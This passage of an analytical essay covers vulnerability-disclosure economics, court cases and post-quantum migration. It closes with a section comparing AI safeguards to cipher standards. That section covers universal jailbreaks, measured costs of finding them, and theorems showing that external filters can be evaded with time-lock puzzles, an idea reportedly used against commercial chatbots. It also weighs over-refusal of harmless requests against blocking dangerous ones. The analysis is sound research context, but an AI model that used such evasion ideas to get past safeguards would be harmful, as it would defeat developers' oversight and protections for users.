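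A published attack does little extra harm when criminals have an easier way in. Churchill quotes a journalist as saying that burglars took little interest in the lock dispute, because a crowbar opened an expensive lock as easily as a common one.

### How long should a researcher wait?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the dispute as a question of timing. In its model, somebody acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, learns of a flaw and decides how long to keep it secret. The maker then decides when to release a patch. A quick patch costs the maker more, while a late one leaves customers exposed for longer. Because the maker bears only part of its customers' losses, it tends to wait longer than would be best for everyone. A deadline gives it a reason to patch sooner, because attacks increase once the flaw is public, and so do the losses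 the maker bears.

In an invented example, a patch that takes t weeks costs the maker $900,000 divided by t. Attackers who already know the flaw cause losses of $10,000 a week. After publication, the losses rise to $90,000 a week until the patch is out. The maker bears a tenth of all losses.

| Flaw stays secret for | Patch comes after | Cost of making the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
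| No limit | 30 weeks | $30,000 | $300,000 | $330,000 |
| 20 weeks | 20 weeks | $45,000 | $200,000 | $245,000 |
| 10 weeks | 10 weeks | $90,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| 5 weeks | 10 weeks | $90,000 | $500,000 | $590,000 |
| 0 weeks | 10 weeks | $90,000 | $900,000 | $990,000 |

Without a deadline, each week of delay costs the maker only $1,000, so it takes 30 weeks to finish. With a ten-week deadline, each week of overrun would cost it $9,000, so it finishes on time. Immediate publication wouldn't get the work done in under ten weeks, because the extra engineering would cost the maker more than it saved, and customers would be exposed to every attacker for all ten weeks. The best wait before publishing in this example is therefore ten weeks.

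Other models give different results because their assumptions about attackers and users differ. Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *To Disclose or Not?*, show that full public disclosure can be rational for people who only want to minimise their own losses, and that under some conditions it is also good for society. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, where makers disclose flaws by releasing updates, disclosure is the best policy only if hackers can easily search for unknown flaws. This condition is close to the Victorian premise that rogues know already, since publishing a flaw gives criminals little help if they would soon have found it anyway.

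Publication causes much larger losses when a standard takes five years to replace. At $90,000 a week, 260 weeks of public exposure cost $23.4 million. At $10,000 a week, a secret flaw would take 45 years to cause the same loss. On these numbers, publication reduces total losses only if the flaw would otherwise have lasted more than 45 years, if attackers were about to find it anyway, or if people can protect themselves before the successor arrives. People often can protect themselves in time. Telephone companies filtered SS7 messages, and banks compared two records of the same card payment, without waiting for a new standard.

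### What happened to patches and attacks

Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, to study how quickly vendors released patches. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. If that ratio held throughout, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. Vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects released patches faster than other vendors. Publication may not have caused all of the speedup for public flaws, since people may choose to publish when they expect a patch soon.

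Publishing a flaw also speeds up attackers. *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012) compared attacks on flaws published in full with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. Mitra and Ransbotham's later analysis found that attacks also reached more of the potential targets. But attack activity ended sooner, according to *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016), so both sides of the 1851 argument could cite the research.

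More recent figures come from Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software and gives makers 90 days to fix them. Of the 376 flaws it reported under that deadline from 2019 to 2021, makers fixed 351, or 93%. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. These figures are consistent with deadlines working, but there is no comparison group without a deadline, and many makers were getting better at shipping updates anyway.

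All these studies measure patches to products, which one maker can usually write and release alone. The result about attackers probably applies to standards too, because a published method saves them the same work wherever the flaw lies. The result about patches applies much less. Publicity can push a maker to work around a weak standard, as browser makers did after BEAST, but no phone maker could have replaced A5/1 on its own. Attacks presumably ended sooner in the software studies because customers installed patches. If there is nothing to install, publication may make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

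### Going to court

In 2008, NXP asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud University from publishing its paper on the Mifare Classic chip. The court refused that July, citing freedom of expression and the public interest in knowing about the weakness. It found that any damage to NXP would come from selling a flawed chip, not from an article about the flaws.

Three weeks later the Boston transit authority won a temporary court order of the kind NXP had been refused. Three MIT students planned to speak at DEF CON about weaknesses in the city's fare cards, some of which used the same chip. On 9 August, the day before the talk, a federal judge ordered them not to give it. But the organisers had already handed out the slides, and the authority had included a more detailed report by the students in its public court filings. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order, because he doubted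 that the computer-crime law the authority had invoked covered giving a talk.

In June 2013 the English High Court went further, temporarily barring researchers from publishing the secret algorithm of Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that has to identify itself before the engine will start. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* recounts that Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues had found weaknesses in the chip and planned to publish them together with the algorithm. They had got the algorithm from software sold with a key-programming tool. The judge thought that the software's makers had probably obtained it improperly, and that publishing it would help car thieves.

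The judge granted Volkswagen a preliminary injunction, which applies until a full trial. The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) called his judgment unusually short. barnoldlaw (2013) pointed out that researchers in this field commonly test commercial products without an invitation. The researchers in this case had also warned the chip's maker about nine months before the planned publication. In August 2015, after long negotiations, they published the paper with one sentence removed.

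These lawsuits seem to have delayed few replacements, if any. The Dutch court allowed publication, and the Netherlands introduced its Mifare travel card anyway. In Boston the details came out despite the order, and the city was still using the chip in 2023. Only the Megamos injunction kept an attack out of print for long. When the paper appeared, Volkswagen said its current Golf and Passat were not vulnerable, so it had apparently started replacing the chip without public pressure.

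At worst, the injunction let carmakers sell vulnerable models for two extra years. If cars last 15 years, the cars sold in those two years make up about 13% of those on the road. Owners of the other cars could not have used the paper to repair their keys, but they could have bought a steering lock two years earlier.

These cases probably understate the effect of legal pressure. When a researcher gives up after a lawyer's letter, there is no court judgment or paper, so nobody can count the standards that stayed in use longer as a result. The legal risk has fallen somewhat in the United States, where the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research.

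### Deadlines, and why shared standards strain them

Many researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The large programmes set the delay in advance. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, Project Zero allows 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws from researchers, allows 120. With a fixed deadline, the two sides don't have to bargain over every flaw, and the maker gains nothing by stalling.

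Project Zero has changed its rules several times. Since 2021, if a maker meets the 90-day deadline, the team waits another 30 days after the fix before it publishes the details, so that customers have time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90. In July 2025 the team began to announce, within a week of each report, which product it had reported and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details. The announcement is meant for companies that build other firms' code into their own products and often pass on fixes late.

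From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. This rule doesn't require anyone to publish the flaw.

Disclosure is much harder to coordinate when the flaw is in a shared standard, because many makers have to keep the secret and finish their fixes on time. Suppose 50 makers use a standard and each has a 95% chance of being ready within 90 days. The chance that all of them are ready is only about 8%. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance that it stays secret is only about 36%. Waiting for the slowest maker makes a leak more likely, but telling fewer makers leaves the others' customers unprotected.

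By March 2008, Dan Kaminsky had found a practical way to make servers accept false addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS), the standard that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Engineers from the main software makers met at Microsoft's headquarters that month, and the makers kept the flaw secret for more than three months before releasing their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw before his talk in August, but the details leaked on 21 July, 13 days after the patches came out.

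The patches made the forgery much harder without changing the standard. This reduced the pressure to adopt DNSSEC, a successor that already existed and lets a server check that an answer is genuine. Most website names still don't use DNSSEC.

A fix can also reveal the flaw. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef found a weakness in WPA2, the standard that had replaced WEP. In July he told the makers whose products he had tested. CERT/CC told a wider group at the end of August, and he published in October. OpenBSD's developers, who were among the first to know, released a patch for their operating system before the agreed date. Anyone who compared the old code with the new could have worked out the flaw while other makers were still preparing their updates. Standards bodies face a similar problem when they write a successor, because many of them discuss drafts in public.

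Equipment needs even longer delays. The researchers who broke TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces in many countries, warned the Dutch authorities in late 2021 and went public about a year and a half later, in the summer of 2023. One of the standard's ciphers reduced its nominal 80-bit key to 32 bits, so a machine that tests a billion keys a second could try every key in about four seconds. Makers could fix some of the other flaws with an update, but users of this cipher had to switch to another one or add a second layer of encryption. Eighteen months was enough time to plan that, but most police forces keep their radios for much longer.

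## Replacement by deadline before any public break: post-quantum cryptography

The largest replacement of security standards now under way began before anyone had publicly demonstrated a break. Most of the internet uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on keys and sign certificates. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a theoretical attack that would break both, but it needs a large quantum computer, and nobody is known to have built one. Governments have set end dates for the old standards anyway, and browsers already use a successor for much of their traffic. Comparing this case with the earlier ones shows how far a replacement can proceed when the attack is only theoretical.

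### What a quantum computer would break

RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. In RSA-2048, the common version, the product has 617 digits.

Shor's attack turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four powers. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49, and the numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can run the calculation on a vast number of powers at once and make the results interfere, so that a measurement reveals the pattern's length.

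A variant of Shor's attack works on elliptic curves. Given two points P and Q with P = dQ, it recovers the number d. Outsiders would have needed this calculation to prove the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. Shor's attack doesn't work on ciphers such as AES, which encrypt traffic once both sides have a key, so the replacement covers only key agreement and signatures.

### Mosca's inequality

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Upgrading later doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until such a computer exists. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable while it still needs to be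 secret.

Suppose a hospital starts its migration in 2026 and finishes in 2034, its records must stay secret for ten years after it sends them, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2040. The secrecy period and the migration together (x + y) take 18 years, but the computer is only 14 years away (z). Records sent after 2030 still need protection in 2040, and the hospital uses the old encryption until 2034, so four years of records are exposed. If it waits for a public demonstration in 2040 and then takes eight years to migrate, 18 years of records are exposed, from 2030 to 2048.

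A forger can't use the machine before it exists, so for signatures x is zero and the hospital only has to finish before 2040. If the machine arrives in 2032 instead, the hospital will spend two years accepting signatures that an attacker can forge, so a shorter forecast makes replacing signatures much more urgent.

### From the call for candidates to the end dates

NIST opened a public competition for quantum-resistant methods in 2016, modeled on its AES competition. Cryptographers submitted 82 candidates, according to *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), a review by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. NIST chose four in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's paper. Of these, ML-KEM is for key agreement, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures.

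In November 2024 Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, set out NIST's draft plan to deprecate the old methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The final version of 27 October 2026 has the same dates, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Others have set their own:

| Who | Announced | Target |
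|---|---|---|
| US government | 2022 | 2035 for federal systems |
| Australia | 2024 | 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Early 2025 | 2035 |
| European Union | Mid-2025 | 2030 or 2035, depending on the use |
| Google | 25 March 2026 | 2029 for its own systems |
| Cloudflare | 7 April 2026 | 2029 for its own products |
| US government | 22 June 2026 | Priority federal systems: end of 2030 for key agreement, end of 2031 for signatures |

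Microsoft has also set a 2029 deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*.

### A few defaults moved most of the traffic

In 2024, 1.8% of the human traffic that Cloudflare handled used post-quantum key agreement. The share passed 50% in late October 2025 and 65% by April 2026, when Cloudflare (2026) announced its new target. With automated traffic included, the share rose from 32% of requests in the third quarter of 2025 to 57% a year later, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data.

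A few organisations brought about most of the move to post-quantum cryptography by making it the default. Cloudflare did so on its servers in October 2022, Chrome on desktop computers in March 2024, and Firefox that November. The encryption library OpenSSL followed in April 2025, and Apple's systems began doing so that autumn. Website owners who used Cloudflare and people who updated their browsers got it without having to decide anything.

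Deadlines probably had little to do with Chrome's switch to post-quantum encryption by default. Chrome switched before NIST had published either the standards or its draft end dates for the older algorithms, and eleven years before the American target of 2035. Google first tried post-quantum encryption in Chrome in 2016, but the larger keys made the browser's opening message too big for one network packet, and some network equipment couldn't handle that. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would otherwise have switched about five years earlier.

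These percentages overstate adoption across the web, because they come from a network whose own servers all support the new method. A scan of the 100,000 most popular domains in September 2025 found support on 39%. Cloudflare also connects to its customers' own servers, and only 3.7% of those supported it. That was more than seven times the 2023 share, but these servers have many separate owners, who each have to add support.

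Key agreement is also easier to replace than signatures because adding the successor is nearly enough. Someone who only records traffic can't interfere with the negotiation, so two modern machines will choose the new method even if both still support the old one. But an attacker who can forge signatures can take part in the negotiation and will ask for the old method, so owners have to switch the old standard off. That was the slow step in replacing RC4 and SSL 3.

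### Signatures and other systems

In October 2025, no public website used a post-quantum certificate. The main obstacle is size. At the lowest security level, an ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and a public key is 1,312 bytes, while an RSA-3072 signature or public key is 384 bytes, according to a NIST presentation by Regenscheid (2026). A first visit to Cloudflare's website involves five signatures and two public keys, which would total 14.7 kilobytes with ML-DSA. In half of all new connections that Cloudflare measured, the server sent the browser 8.1 kilobytes or less in total.

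Cloudflare estimated that nine extra kilobytes would slow the start of a connection by about 15%, while the Chrome team wants to stay below 10%. Cloudflare and Google are therefore working on a new kind of certificate that replaces most of the signatures with a proof of under 800 bytes. Cloudflare plans to offer it to visitors by mid-2027. Regenscheid expects particular trouble where bandwidth is limited, as in satellite navigation and messages between vehicles.

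Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS45* reports that Cloudflare now supports post-quantum signatures on connections to its customers' servers. Encrypted links between a company's sites, which use a different protocol from the web, lagged behind it for years even in post-quantum key agreement. Cloudflare made that generally available for those links only in April 2026.

### Smaller machines on paper

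Progress towards a quantum break is hard to see from outside. According to Cloudflare, the largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15. Researchers instead estimate how many qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, the attack would need. Physical qubits are noisy, so a design may need hundreds of them to make one reliable qubit.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to under a million qubits without assuming better hardware, though the attack would take up to a week. The saving came partly from approximate arithmetic, which needs far fewer reliable qubits, and partly from storing idle qubits more densely. Cloudflare made what it called a wild guess that machines double in size every 18 months. At that rate, a twenty-fold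 reduction would bring the break forward by six and a half years.

More estimates followed in 2026:

| Published | Target | Physical qubits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | RSA-2048 | 100,000 | Connections between qubits that nobody has demonstrated in such a chip |
| March | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | A scaled-up version of Google's existing chips |
| March | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 10,000 | Movable atoms as qubits |
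| October | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 | Qubits that resist one type of error for about 100 years |

The lowest estimates rely on the most optimistic assumptions. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Alice & Bob, a company developing cat qubits, made the October estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. They acknowledge that it requires stability far beyond anything measured so far. Companies that build quantum computers also have an interest in showing that a small one would be powerful.

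Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published the larger March estimate, which makes more conservative assumptions about hardware, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They reduced the number of qubits nearly twenty-fold from earlier estimates and put the running time at 18 to 23 minutes. They didn't publish their method because they thought it might help attackers before people could switch to post-quantum cryptography.

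To support the claim, the researchers published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check a statement without learning the secret behind it. Their secret circuit performs the most computationally demanding step of the attack. A program ran it on 9,000 test inputs derived from a hash of the circuit itself, so the researchers couldn't simply pick tests it would pass. This is a new answer to the old dispute about publishing, but it only proves that the circuit exists. The estimate of how many physical qubits the attack needs still depends on assumptions about a machine nobody has built.

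### Did the estimates move the deadlines?

Gidney's estimate of May 2025 had no visible effect on the deadlines. The European Union published its roadmap soon afterwards with the usual dates of 2030 and 2035, and Gidney supported the dates in NIST's draft. He didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he didn't want security to depend on progress being slow.

The March 2026 estimates had a clearer effect. Cloudflare moved its target to 2029 a week later and gave both of that month's results as the reason. Google had announced its own 2029 target on 25 March, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a few days before it published its elliptic-curve estimate. It presumably knew the result already. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* cited better hardware and error correction as well as lower factoring estimates, and gave priority to signatures. This fits Mosca's inequality,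 since signatures become urgent when z is small.

The American government's reasons for setting earlier dates are less clear. The June order came less than three months after the new estimates, but FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* presents the earlier dates as an adjustment now that NIST has issued its standards, which it hadn't done when the government chose 2035. NIST kept 2035 as the final date for everything else.

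A better theoretical attack can therefore partly take the place of a demonstration, at least for companies that control their own products and employ people who can judge the attack. Wiener's 1993 estimate for DES did not have that effect on the banks. Outsiders have to take the new estimates on trust. The cryptography engineer Valsorda admits, "I don't actually know what all the physics in those papers means", and says he relies on what the experts tell him. EFF built its DES-cracking machine for people who wouldn't take experts' estimates on trust.

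Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller public test, breaking a 512-bit version of Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Ordinary computers can already do this, so a success would endanger little. The test would take about 6,700 qubits by their count, compared with 23,000 for RSA-2048. If machines double in size every 18 months, it would come only about two and a half years before RSA-2048 is broken. That is enough warning to be useful to a browser maker, but it's far too late for the hospital in the example.

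### SIKE: a break before deployment

The successors could turn out to be weak too. SIKE, a candidate for key agreement, had attractively small keys, and Google and Cloudflare tried it in real browser connections in 2018. It was still under consideration at NIST in 2022, when two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke it on an ordinary computer. This took 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

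The break did users almost no harm. SIKE was not widely used, and the 2018 test had combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both. Browsers today also combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method.

If makers had built SIKE alone into equipment that lasts ten years and can't receive updates, 37% of those devices would still be using it in 2032, according to the renewal model used earlier. Anyone with recordings of their traffic could have started reading them in 2022, without waiting for a quantum computer. NIST could simply drop SIKE, whereas replacing SHA-1 on the web took twelve years from the first theoretical attack.

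Public breaks are very effective at this stage. NIST received 40 candidates for additional signature standards in July 2023, and by February 2024 researchers had completely broken ten of them. But a published attack can be wrong. In April 2024, Yilei Chen claimed to have found a quantum attack on problems closely related to those behind ML-KEM. Experts took ten days to find a fatal error in the attack. If companies had abandoned ML-KEM at once, they would have given up their best option because of a mistaken claim.

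### Will anyone meet the deadlines?

The main objection to replacing standards by deadline is that people miss deadlines when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Federal agencies largely ignored NIST's first deadline for SHA-1. In November 2026 Ari Schwartz, managing director of cybersecurity services at the law firm Venable, told congressional staff that policymakers often pay for security only after an incident, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. He said "we lose" if that approach is applied to traffic that has been recorded for later decryption.

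Early signs support the objection. In May 2026, experts said many agencies couldn't confidently identify the cryptography protecting their systems, according to FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The government had told agencies to inventory it without giving them new money to do so. In October, government auditors still found the preparations inadequate, according to Nextgov reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

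NIST says past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full integration. At that pace, the transition to the post-quantum standards published in August 2024 would finish between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the 2035 deadline would therefore require a transition near the fast end of that range, and the 2030 deadline for priority systems would require a much faster one.

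The web's progress on key agreement shows that standards can be replaced without a visible break, but that progress came from software defaults, which can't replace an agency's old equipment. Purchasing rules may do more to get that equipment replaced. The June order calls for a rule requiring federal suppliers to support the new standards by the end of 2030. In 2027, France's cybersecurity agency will stop vetting products that lack quantum-safe encryption. A supplier that misses such a deadline loses sales, as a certificate authority lost customers when browsers stopped trusting it.

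Schwartz offered the preparations for the year 2000 as a model of spending money before the damage occurs. That deadline had the advantage that nobody could move it. Governments can postpone their deadlines for post-quantum cryptography, as the card networks twice did with their deadline for petrol pumps.

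## How AI safeguards differ from a cryptographic standard

The agencies replacing RSA know what to remove and which published standards to adopt. After a public demonstration against an AI model's safeguards, what to change is less clear, because AI developers have no common safeguard standard. Each developer builds its own layers of protection, and separate documents cover how to test models and report the results. A demonstration may lead to changes in some of these layers and documents but not others.

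### Layers of protection, and documents about them

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from giving dangerous help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several that protect Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, and a companion post by Anthropic adds access controls to the list:

- **Refusal training** teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
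- **Safety classifiers** are smaller, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.
- **Access controls** limit who can use a model or its riskier abilities.
- **Offline monitoring** searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. It can get an account closed but can't take back an answer.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Layers of safeguards help most when they fail independently. If three independent layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a request that gets past the first layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, one in 40 gets through.

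AI safety frameworks mostly describe procedures for deciding when a developer needs stronger safeguards, and they don't specify a design the way the AES standard specifies a cipher. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each of the forum's member companies has published a framework that names the main risks, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and promises extra safeguards once a model crosses one. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based mainly on the European Union's code of practice.

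People who expect jailbreaks to lead to "stronger standards" may mean different things. A stronger safeguard, such as a retrained classifier, makes dangerous help harder to get. A stronger testing requirement makes developers look for weaknesses, but the model doesn't change until someone acts on the results. A shared severity scale helps developers and governments agree on how serious a jailbreak is, but doesn't fix it. These kinds of changes can happen separately. After the Jeep attack, for example, the recall came years before the UN rule on cyber risk, and the weak CAN standard stayed in use.

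### No successor known to resist the attack

When EFF's machine found a DES key in 1998, Triple DES already existed, and anyone could calculate that no such machine would ever search all its possible keys. Nobody can do that calculation for a new safety classifier, so its developer learns whether it resists a new technique only when somebody tries that technique. Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

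Cryptography doesn't offer certainty either. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and SIKE looked promising until researchers broke it. Confidence in AES comes from decades of failed public attacks on a design that hasn't changed. AI developers keep replacing their models and classifiers and usually keep the classifiers secret, so a failed attack on one version is much weaker evidence that the next is secure.

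It can also be unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a break. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it considers probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only these requests answered has defeated the classifier without producing anything the company considers dangerous. Researchers may disagree with the developer about whether such a jailbreak is minor, and the developer has an obvious interest in saying it is. Bramah's lockmakers made a similar defence in 1851, when they blamed the old padlock and stood by its design.

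| Question | DES, 1998 | Mifare Classic, 2008 | RC4 in Windows, 2014 | Hosted AI model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a successor known to resist the attack? | Yes, Triple DES | Yes, cards with AES | Partly: AES made guessing much slower | No |
| What measures the break? | Keys to try | Time to find the key | Passwords to try | Nothing agreed |
| What does the fix stop? | All practical key searches | Attacks on the old cipher | Fast password guessing | Mainly the reported technique |
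| Who bears most of the cost? | Owners of old equipment | Transport companies | Networks with old devices | The developer, and users with harmless requests |
| Who controls the default? | Makers and banks | Transport companies | Microsoft | The developer |

### Pricing a jailbreak

Diffie and Hellman could estimate the cost of trying every DES key from the key's length and the price of hardware, without building a machine. That estimate is also the most an attacker would need to spend, since trying every key always works. An AI safeguard's design doesn't provide a way to calculate a similar maximum.

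FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, has measured the cost of one kind of search for jailbreaks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk.

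In the results published in July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI put the cost for those models above $14,200.

The $58 is a ceiling, like the cost of a key search, because an attacker needn't spend more than about that. The $14,200 is a minimum for this method only, and someone with a better method might pay far less. Chance could also have affected the result, because FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random. If one such attack in a thousand worked, a test of that size would still find none 37% of the time.

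Other measures can rank the same jailbreaks in the opposite order. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives a formula for a score out of 10:

10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the last is the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that works perfectly on everything scores 10, even if it reveals only information available in any library. One that works on one model out of ten, from one vendor out of five, and gives skilled attackers something they can't get elsewhere scores only 6.65, even with full marks for subjects and quality. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale would rank the second higher because it gives most weight to what an attacker gains over existing tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

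### What a fix stops, and what it blocks by mistake

Triple DES stopped key-search machines that nobody had yet designed. A classifier retrained after a jailbreak may stop the reported technique almost completely, as Anthropic says its new classifier for Fable 5 does, but that is weak evidence that it will stop unreported ones. The developer can also block some of those in advance by widening its safety margin, though this means refusing more harmless requests.

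Harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so this cost can be large. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous:

| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (catches 95%, 1% false alarms) | 950 | About 100,000 |
| Strict (catches 99%, 5% false alarms) | 990 | About 500,000 |

The strict setting stops an additional 40 dangerous requests and refuses an additional 400,000 harmless ones, or 10,000 for each dangerous request stopped. That may be worth it if one of the 40 could help cause a catastrophe, but it probably isn't if they are all minor. Replacing a cipher rarely involves such a trade-off. AES, for example, was more secure than Triple DES and much faster.

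AI safeguards must judge what a request means and often what the person intends, whereas a cipher only needs the right key. This judgment is especially difficult in cybersecurity because, as Anthropic points out, defenders search code for weaknesses as part of their job, and an attacker may start the same way. Checking who is asking could help, and cryptography does that well. Anthropic expects to keep blocking many high-risk tasks that security professionals do legitimately until it can better limit access to "known good actors".

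A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only dangerous answers. Scale AI's *Fortress* avoids this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one and scoring refusals of both. Marcus, in *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, argues that every guardrail so far has been too restrictive or too permissive, and that language models "simply aren't built for safety". If he is right, the replacement for a broken safeguard would have to be a different kind of AI. FAR.AI's reported results suggest he is too pessimistic about how well safeguards can resist attack, though they don't show how many harmless requests the two strongest models refused.

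### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Two mathematical arguments seem to rule out a reliable successor altogether. The first, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, concerns filters that sit outside a model and check the prompts people send it. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Otherwise the developer could use the filter in the model's place.
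2. The filter's designers can try prompts on the model, but the filter can't see the model's inner workings when in use.
3. The filter must let harmless prompts through with high probability, and there are many different ones.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve.

In the original time-lock puzzle, the solver squares a number many times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. A large quantum computer could find the primes, but newer puzzles rely on problems that may be hard even for a quantum computer.

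Under these assumptions, for any source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that together defeat every such filter. The model has enough computing power to solve a puzzle that the filter can't, so the filter can't distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that every model is like this. Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The 2007 warning about Dual_EC_DRBG was limited in a similar way, since it showed that a back door was possible but not that there was one.

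The gap in computing power also appears to matter in practice. Another team used the same general idea to get past the filters of several commercial chatbots, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*. Still, the article's title overstates the theorem, which doesn't establish how hard it is to find a jailbreak for a particular model. The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards inside the model, or a filter about as powerful as the model. A developer could pay for such a filter, but would then need a way to ensure that the filter itself behaved well.

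Two further theorems cover much more powerful filters, but only when the model cooperates with the attacker. Another theorem covers filters that check answers, even those that run for longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. Ball and colleagues note that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter that checks answers is trivial to build. The theorem is therefore no reason to stop checking for plainly dangerous answers.

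Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That is right if "safe" means guaranteed for every possible model, but developers still have good reason to use filters alongside refusal training.

### The argument about finite guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The argument, by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that any consistent finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev considers a checker that verifies statements about forbidden prompts. The proof goes roughly as follows:

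1. Pick a large number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, but infinitely many forbidden prompts. For some forbidden prompt x, it is therefore true that "every program that prints x is longer than n bits".
2. Write a program that searches all possible proofs until the checker accepts one for a statement of this kind, and then prints that x.
3. This program can be short. It needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, and writing down a million, for example, takes only 20 bits.
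4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have printed x, and the statement would be false. The checker can therefore never verify any such statement, although some of them are true.

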